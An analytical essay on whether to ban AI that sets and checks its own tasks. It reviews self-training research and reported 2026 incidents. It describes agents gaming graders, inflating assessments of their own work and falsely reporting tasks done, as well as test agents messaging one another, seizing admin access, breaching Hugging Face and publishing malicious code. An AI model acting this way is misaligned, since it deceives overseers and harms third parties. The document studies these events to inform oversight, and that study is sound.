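In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting before each generation, and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption before the first generation, and life survives on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 where somebody is alive to count eruptions, and only 1 in 11 of those planets had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the rate that survivors see.

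Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion drawn from it. Survival is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, because life seldom lasts long on a planet where they are common. Suppose life has survived 11 generations with one eruption. That history is about 72 times as likely if the chance of an eruption in each generation is 1 in 11 than if it is 1 in 2. The deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect this ratio, because it reduces both likelihoods by the same factor. Survivors should therefore estimate a rate close to the one they observe.

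People find the shadow plausible partly because of an analogy with fishing. If Sarah's net has six-inch holes, she learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas replies that she would learn a great deal from the same catch if she knew that someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, even though she still couldn't have caught a small one. She should therefore go by what her evidence supports, whether or not she could have had different evidence. He also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from a safe distance and would have survived to see a fatal catastrophe there. The Martian and an observer on Earth know the same facts about eruptions, so there's no good reason for them to reach different estimates.

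Thomas has the better argument, but it matters more for volcanoes than for AI. As he says, we have little evidence when a catastrophe would come from a hypothetical technology. A selection effect also couldn't have hidden smaller disasters, because if an AI agent had killed a million people, everyone else would know. The absence of such disasters is therefore ordinary evidence about the systems people have built so far.

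### Rutherford's moonshine

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron hits a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which hit further nuclei. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium nuclei split, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the *Science* article on long-term planning agents, retells the story in *Human Compatible* (2019) as a warning to people who dismiss superintelligent AI.

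Rutherford was right about the method he knew. Physicists who fired protons at atoms used far more energy than they got back, because so few protons hit a nucleus. But he wrongly extended this conclusion to every possible method, even though James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron a year earlier had made another one conceivable. People risk the same mistake if they infer from today's AI, which humans prompt and check, that AI will stay harmless.

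But we remember Rutherford's remark because it was wrong. A fair test would need a list of the dangers that experts dismissed and the dangers that people feared before the outcomes were known. Several famous fears came to nothing. In 1974, Paul Berg and other biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, in case an engineered microbe spread disease. The following year, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for containing such microbes. Regulators later relaxed their requirements as experience suggested that the fears were exaggerated. In 2008, some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

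The collider's defenders could point out that cosmic rays have produced collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. There is no comparable natural record for AI agents. The biologists had none either, but they could start with weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories and learn as they went. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on how much they can learn about strong agents by testing weak ones, and Cohen thinks the most important tests would mislead them.

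### From "possible" to "prohibit"

To get from the possibility of disaster to a ban, the reader needs four more premises:

1. AI that sets its own tasks and checks its own work has more than a negligible chance of causing a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be grave or irreversible.
3. A ban would make it less likely.
4. What people lose through the ban is tolerable, considering how much risk it removes.

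Few people will dispute the gravity of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The reader addresses the drawbacks of a ban by predicting that humanity will flourish without crossing the line. But the reader describes the catastrophe only as "possible", without saying how likely it is, and assumes that a ban would work.

On average, a ban does more good than harm if how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe, is greater than the benefit forgone. A ban that developers evade may therefore achieve very little, even if the danger is great.

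Suppose a ban would delay by ten years medical advances that would save a million lives a year, and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. The delay would lead to ten million deaths, which is 1/800 of eight billion, so the ban would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.125 percentage points to prevent as many deaths on average as it caused. If the risk without a ban is 1%, the ban has to remove an eighth of it. If the risk is 0.1%, even a ban that eliminated it would cause more deaths on average than it prevented.

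The calculation leaves out the value of keeping options open. A government can lift a ban on a type of agent when researchers know more, but nobody can reverse extinction. This favours waiting, as long as people learn something while they wait. The advantage is not decisive, because the deaths of the patients who die during the delay are also irreversible.

### Precaution under uncertainty

Break-even calculations need probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor say no one has reliable ones for extinction by AI. Precautionary principles offer a way to act without them. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Like the reader's point about impossibility, this removes one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't settle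 which measures are worth taking.

In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a more demanding rule, adapted from John Rawls. Under this rule, called maximin, decision-makers choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because always following maximin would rule out even crossing a road, Gardiner would use it only when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would risk an unacceptable outcome by choosing differently. The threats must also be realistic.

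The reader's remark that AI will be "fabulously productive" anyway therefore matters to the argument. If it is true, people already get most of what they want from AI that humans prompt and verify, and have little reason to gamble for more. Castro, who expects more capable AI to speed up medical discoveries, would dispute this, and so might a patient whose only hope was a drug that a more autonomous system would find in time. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, so a merely possible disaster is not enough. Cohen's five assumptions could help meet this requirement because they describe how the disaster would come about, but his critics doubt that training produces the kind of agents he describes.

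The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions can create risks of their own. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid a meltdown may burn more coal. Because every option carries some serious risk, a principle that forbade all such risks would forbid every option, including doing nothing. In his view, people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some dangers and overlook others. Someone might worry, for instance, that an autonomous agent could cause a pandemic, but forget that a ban could stop an agent from ending one. Sunstein does accept a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators consider costs.

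The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to answer the objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He asks anyone who uses the principle to state how serious a harm must be and how much evidence is enough, and then to judge the precaution by the same standards. If it is enough that an agent could conceivably kill everyone, it is also enough that a ban could conceivably do so, and the principle can't justify the ban. If the standard is a scientifically credible mechanism, supporters have to show that Cohen's argument meets it, and opponents have to describe an equally credible way for a ban to end in catastrophe. The opponents' task looks harder, because the likely harms of a ban are mostly lost benefits. Steel also wants the precaution with the fewest drawbacks that does the job. A rule against long-term planning agents alone, or a waiting period like Amodei's, would take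 priority over a wider ban if it reduced the risk as much.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A supporter of the ban could argue that the probability of extinction hardly matters because the loss would include all future generations. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Nick Bostrom used a figure of 10^16 future lives on Earth to calculate that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. With his figure in the earlier example, a ban that led to ten million deaths would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk by one in a billion.

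No argument about AI agents is precise enough to establish or exclude a one-in-a-billion chance. Opponents of the ban could use the same arithmetic, because a prohibited agent might have had a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity from something else, and the result would then favor whichever side told the more extravagant story.

One response is to ignore very small chances. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon suggested treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, since that was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, and such men don't worry about it. But if there were a thousand separate risks, each just under the limit, this rule would ignore all of them, even though the chance that at least one would happen is nearly 10%. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" that any way of ranking gambles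 will sometimes let a minute chance of a vast gain outweigh everything else, refuse a vast gain to avoid a minute extra risk, or rank the options in a circle.

Someone who puts the risk from autonomous agents at around 1% does not need to resolve this paradox. In the earlier example, which counted only people now alive, a ban at that level of risk would break even if it removed just an eighth of the danger.

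## How far AI already sets its own tasks and checks its own work

By late 2026, people had built several partial versions of AI that sets its own tasks and checks its own work. Some models generated their own exercises, and a program checked the answers. Others judged their own work on problems people had chosen. A few experimental systems both generated their own exercises and judged their own answers.

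### A model that writes its own exercises

Developers improve a model's reasoning by giving it questions with known answers and rewarding it when it gets them right. People normally write or select these questions, which is slow and expensive. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead had one language model make up programming exercises, solve them, and learn from both.

Each exercise consists of a short program, an input and the output that the program produces. Take a program that doubles a number and adds three, so that an input of 4 gives an output of 11. The model practises in three ways:

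- **Deduction:** it sees the program and the 4, and predicts the 11.
- **Abduction:** it sees the program and the 11, and looks for an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that must also work on pairs it hasn't seen.

Training repeats the following loop:

1. The model reads some earlier exercises and proposes new ones that differ from them.
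2. A code executor, which is ordinary software that runs programs, tries out each proposal. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results on two runs. For the others, the executor's output becomes the answer key.
3. The model attempts the exercises, and the executor marks its answers.
4. The model earns one reward for correct answers and another for proposing useful exercises.
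5. The training algorithm uses both rewards to adjust the model.

The reward for proposing an exercise is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts in which the model solves it. The reward is zero for exercises that the model always or never solves, because it has little to learn from them. The formula therefore favours the hardest exercises that the model can sometimes solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for an exercise solved once, 0.5 for one solved four times, and 0.125 for one solved seven times.

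The researchers supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. They tested the method on a small coding model with 7 billion weights. Its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its training exercises were about code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

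"Zero" describes only this stage of training, because the model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing and code. The researchers also chose the three types of exercise, the reward formula and the forbidden packages. The model could propose any program within those rules, but it couldn't switch to another subject, such as history.

Zhao and colleagues also noticed that a version based on Meta's Llama model occasionally produced worrying reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". The executor checks only answers, so a model could earn the full reward for a correct answer even if its reasoning was alarming.

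### A model that marks its own proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Running code can't establish whether such a proof is sound, and a formal proof checker can do so only after somebody translates the proof into a formal language.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal error. They then trained a second model, the verifier, by rewarding it for giving scores close to the mathematicians'. But the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while citing an error that wasn't there. So they trained a third model to rate whether the verifier's objections were valid, and included its ratings in the verifier's reward. By those ratings,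 the average quality of the objections rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

At first, when Shao and colleagues asked the model to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore gave the quality of the proof a weight of 0.76 in the model's reward and the accuracy of its self-assessment a weight of 0.24. The model now receives a higher reward for reporting a fault than for hiding it, provided the verifier can recognise the fault. If a proof is worthless, the model receives 0.24 for saying so with accurate reasons and nothing for claiming the proof is perfect. If a proof deserves 0.5, the model receives 0.62 for an accurate report and at most 0.50 for claiming the proof is perfect.

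Shao and colleagues gradually replaced human grading of proofs with automatic labels. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof and kept an objection only if most of the follow-up checks upheld it. The last two rounds of training used only these automatic labels, and spot checks suggested that they agreed well with expert opinion.

For its hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates in which the best human scored 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own assessment. When the model failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its attempt.

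Developers can therefore partly train away leniency. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because experts largely agree on whether a proof is valid. They agree much less on whether a research direction is promising, so it would be harder to collect scores for training a verifier.

In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang and colleagues trained two copies of a model without an executor or expert scores. One copy posed mathematics problems and the other solved them. They treated the solver's most common answer as correct, so a mistake the solver usually made would be rewarded. They rewarded the problem-posing copy most for problems on which about half of the solver's answers matched its most common one. Test scores improved, but as the problems became harder, the share of the solver's most common answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judging by a stronger model's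 answers.

### From prompts to loops

Most people who use AI agents never train a model. The main change for them in 2026 was that they went from writing prompts to designing loops. To design a loop, they had to decide in advance what would start the agent, what would count as finished, and when the agent should stop without finishing.

This makes checking much more important, because nobody may look at the work between rounds. The newsletter writer rickhigh, in *Loop / Harness Engineering*, describes an agent that reports success when half the functions contain only placeholders, two files are missing and the code doesn't compile. The recommended remedy is to separate the maker from the checker, in one of three ways:

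- A second model rates the work from poor to excellent and sends back comments. The loop ends when the rating is high enough, when the second model sees no point in further changes, or when the agent reaches a limit on attempts.
- Anthropic runs the second model as a service. The developer writes the criteria in plain English, and the agent gets up to three rounds by default and 20 at most.
- A program intercepts the agent's next action and suspends it while tests run. The action goes ahead only if they pass.

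In all three cases a person still writes the standard, but only once, and the loop may then apply it to work that no human reads.

Many developers still read the code that AI writes. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of the code while the engineer directed and reviewed. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more lines don't mean better software. But engineers who read everything they approved would still have eight times as much to read, so they would have to spend far more of their day reading or read less carefully.

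### When the checker is too lenient

Khullar and colleagues found that models overrate their own broken patches and also underestimate the risks of their own work. In one experiment, they led models to write insecure code by hiding instructions in the comments of software projects. A model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as the model's own earlier work as when it appeared in a new conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 0 out of 10 when the leak appeared to be its own, but at 9 or 10 when it did not. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

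The bias depends more on whether the work appears in the model's own part of the conversation than on telling the model that it wrote the work, which does not produce the bias by itself. The effect is strongest when the model has just generated the work. A company that tests its checker on a fixed set of examples from other sources may therefore greatly overestimate how well the checker will work in use.

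These results support separating the maker from the checker, but not everything rickhigh says about it. The newsletter attributes missed errors to the model's weights as well as its context, since a model that misses an error while writing may miss it again while reviewing. That can happen, but the patch experiment suggests that reviewing in a fresh context can provide much of the benefit of using a different model, at least on small tasks.

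Even good tests can miss a lot, though the newsletter also claims that a checker written in Python has no blind spots. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a short study in its *Notes* on patches that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have satisfied the people who maintain the software, so a loop that accepted every passing patch would have accepted a lot of unwanted work. METR adds that agents might do better with human feedback or better prompting.

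An agent can also pass a check by exploiting a weakness in it. METR ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model had exploited the checks. It did not consider the figures robust.

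Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at a long task, of which 40 succeed without gaming the check, 30 pass by gaming it, and 30 fail. Its success rate is 40% if evaluators count the gamed runs as failures, 57% if they leave them out, and 70% if they count them as successes. A time horizon is the task length at which this rate crosses 50%, so the treatment of gamed runs can determine whether the task falls within the horizon. An automatic scorer that didn't detect the gaming would report 70%.

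### What AI companies say about their own research

AI companies now publish estimates of how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that Claude carried out the work under human supervision. Anthropic notes that its own models rated Claude's contribution. The trend may well be right, but the 26% would be easier to trust if people had also rated a sample of the same work.

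OpenAI announced that month that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set priorities, assess results and decide what to release. OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six phases, from choosing research directions to communicating findings. Use of the agents grew throughout the year, but they rarely did high-level planning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that jobs that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention more than half the time.

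OpenAI published new figures in November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegated, so the models needn't have improved as much as these numbers suggest. Success varied a lot between types of work:

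| Type of work | Estimated share that agents completed on their own |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An environment typically combines tasks for a model with software that scores its attempts. The environments figure is especially relevant here because whoever builds an environment decides what the next model will practise and what counts as success. In Absolute Zero, a model did part of this for short programs, while OpenAI's agents, working on real systems, usually still needed help.

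TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that appear complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) summarises the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers who worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that Codex had identified key insights. Another said that the main idea was human but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers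 in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

These are recollections, and people may be reluctant to credit a machine with their best work. But if the recollections are accurate, AI had begun to contribute to research ideas at OpenAI within about two months. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

People can also lose control of the details without handing over any decisions. Infobae reports that in October, OpenAI's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days, or about 46 hours of work, per researcher every calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only reviewing this work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Much of it, such as watching a training run that goes smoothly, may need little attention. But at this ratio, nobody can follow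 every step, and a researcher who approves a result often has to rely on tests, summaries or other agents.

### An outside estimate of the speed-up

Companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, and perhaps other reasons to play it down, so an outside assessment is useful. METR published one on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

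METR mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

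The estimate depends on the choice of models and methods. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses, and only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. Blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't test those models.

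METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. But AI mostly acted as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remain in control of the research, although METR sees "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". AI can therefore speed up AI research considerably while people still choose the goals, and a rule that applied only to self-prompting systems would not affect this kind of acceleration.

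According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion.

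Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures, estimating on average in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a company doesn't speed up as much as each person in it. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

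The most serious limitation is that Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public having to take METR's word for much of the argument. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements.

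In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name, went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish emphasised METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. All three views could be correct, because research can speed up dramatically before AI can do it alone.

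### Who still chooses the goals

The premise behind the reader's proposed prohibition, that humans prompt today's AI and verify its work, is now only partly true. The table separates choosing a purpose from choosing each task.

| System | Who chose the purpose | Who sets each task | Who decides whether the work passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's research agents | Researchers | Mostly researchers | Mostly researchers, with help from tests |
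| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Researchers | People who write contest problems | The model, though experts marked the final proofs |
| Absolute Zero | Researchers | The model | A code executor |
| R-Zero | Researchers | One copy of the model | The other copy, by majority vote |
| The hourly bug-report routine | A developer | Whoever reports a bug | Another agent |

AI systems can be classified by whether a human or an AI prompts them and whether a human or an AI verifies their work. With most research agents, a human does both, although the volume of their work is shifting some verification to AI. With DeepSeekMath-V2, a human prompts and AI verifies. With R-Zero, AI does both, which is the combination the reader wants to prohibit. The bug-report routine also belongs in that category if a standing order doesn't count as a prompt. Absolute Zero doesn't fit this classification because the model sets the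 tasks but neither a person nor an AI system grades the answers.

People chose the purpose in every row. Nobody has shown that an AI system reliably picks its own long-term aim and pursues it without anyone else deciding whether the aim is worthwhile, which is roughly what Srinivasan means by "agentic". But the prohibited cell already contains systems, including one from a modest research project that only practises mathematics and one for office work that only fixes reported bugs. With tasks this limited, their record so far provides little evidence about extinction.

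An AI agent working toward a purpose set by a human can also adopt intermediate goals that a human wouldn't approve, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed.

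## Whether removing the human adds a distinct danger

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were very good at breaking into computers. OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its commercial products, and nobody was watching the agents closely. Any of these facts could explain the damage, but only the lack of close monitoring supports a rule about who prompts AI and who verifies its work. A supporter of the ban has to explain why an agent with the same skill and access would do more harm without a person involved.

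### What a person could change

Mistakes build up when nobody corrects them. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, it will finish a 100-step job without one only 37% of the time. A checker that catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes raises this to 90%, and one that repairs six out of ten raises it to 67%, but a person who approves everything leaves it at 37%.

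A good checker can also be too slow. Someone who reads an agent's work a week later can still reject a bad draft, but can't get stolen data back.

People also notice when an assignment makes no sense, and an employee given an impossible task will usually ask about it. An agent with nobody to ask may keep looking for another way to produce the required result, and a supervisor who sees only that result may never learn how the agent got it.

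Finally, copies of one model share its faults. If 500 employees each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a crime their colleagues were committing, the chance that at least one would report it would be over 99%. If 500 copies of a model all behaved alike, the chance would still be 1%. A human supervisor restores some independence, but a different model or an ordinary program might too.

None of these mechanisms requires an agent that, like Cohen's, plans to seize control of its reward. But in each case, a human helps only if they would notice the problem and act in time.

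### Agents that gave each other orders

The most detailed account of the July attack on Hugging Face is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee who spent six days at OpenAI. According to the paper, people set the original tasks. Each agent had to break into a test program through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. Some found a way to leave each other messages, and within five days about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

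Many of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), said that the agents that broke into another company were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think that most were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents had already worked out what data to submit, but they reasoned as if the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the data the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got it.

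The evidence about the agents' motives is fairly rough. AI systems classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. They classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and the solutions or attempts for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and OpenAI's own report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test and harmed Hugging Face in the process.

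Self-direction did contribute, because the agents began to prompt one another. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents sacrificed their chances of finishing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran.

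The agents also tended to fail together. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one experimental model. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Agents occasionally restrained each other. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited the others to consent or veto, and ethical objections ended the plan.

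Early on 11 July, an agent extracted private data from Hugging Face's servers, and less than 12 hours later another agent was running its own code on them. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its agents until 20 July.

### The people who could have stopped them

Humans were involved. In late May, OpenAI staff saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a monitoring alarm to agents taking the same kind of test, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents overloaded a shared service until it failed, and investigators discovered that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again.

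Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating on a message board, or understand how much it mattered. They had the power to stop the agents but did not understand what the agents were doing.

At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, someone outside the test stopped an agent. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated hacking challenges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by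 a single agent, and later agents reused the accounts and files it had left behind, so these figures don't mean that Mythos 5 has a 21% chance of misbehaving.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It posed online as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only inside a sealed environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

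Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the test environment.

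The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic could reach had noticed anything.

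The fourth piece of evidence, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), describes a test with much more human involvement. The AI agents had email accounts, long-term memory, chat channels and broad control of their own virtual computers. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail. The 11 resulting case studies include agents that disclosed sensitive information, obeyed people who had no authority over them, and reported finishing work they had not finished. People started most of the agents' actions. The agents could schedule tasks for themselves but rarely did, and they tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owners told them to act independently.

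| Case | Who set the task | Who was checking | Whether a person could have prevented the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's researchers, then other agents | Security tools and on-call staff, but nobody reading the agents' reasoning as they worked | Probably, by removing the impossible tasks or stopping the tests in June |
| AISI's tests | AISI's researchers | General security monitoring, which raised the alarm on the fourth day | A maintainer did prevent the worst of it; someone watching the run could have acted sooner |
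| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic and its testing partner | Nobody in real time; a review found the earliest cases about three months later | Very probably, by telling the models which systems were off limits or by watching the runs |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Mostly the researchers who were trying to break the agents | The agents' owners and other researchers | Sometimes, but people with no authority over the agents prompted some of the harm |

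In the first three cases, a person wrote the original task, so requiring humans to write the prompts would have changed little unless the rule also covered the sub-tasks that agents invent. A person following the agents' work would have made more difference. An automatic monitor might have too. OpenAI estimates that the one it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

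### The case that careless testing was to blame

Three of the four sets of failures happened in tests of hacking ability, where attacking a computer was the assignment. The testers had disabled safeguards to measure the most a model could do. AISI had also given its agents access to the open internet, and in some runs its instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. *Agents of Chaos* ignored the software's security advice that such agents are not meant for use by several people. Failures under these conditions tell us little about how safe the agents are in normal use.

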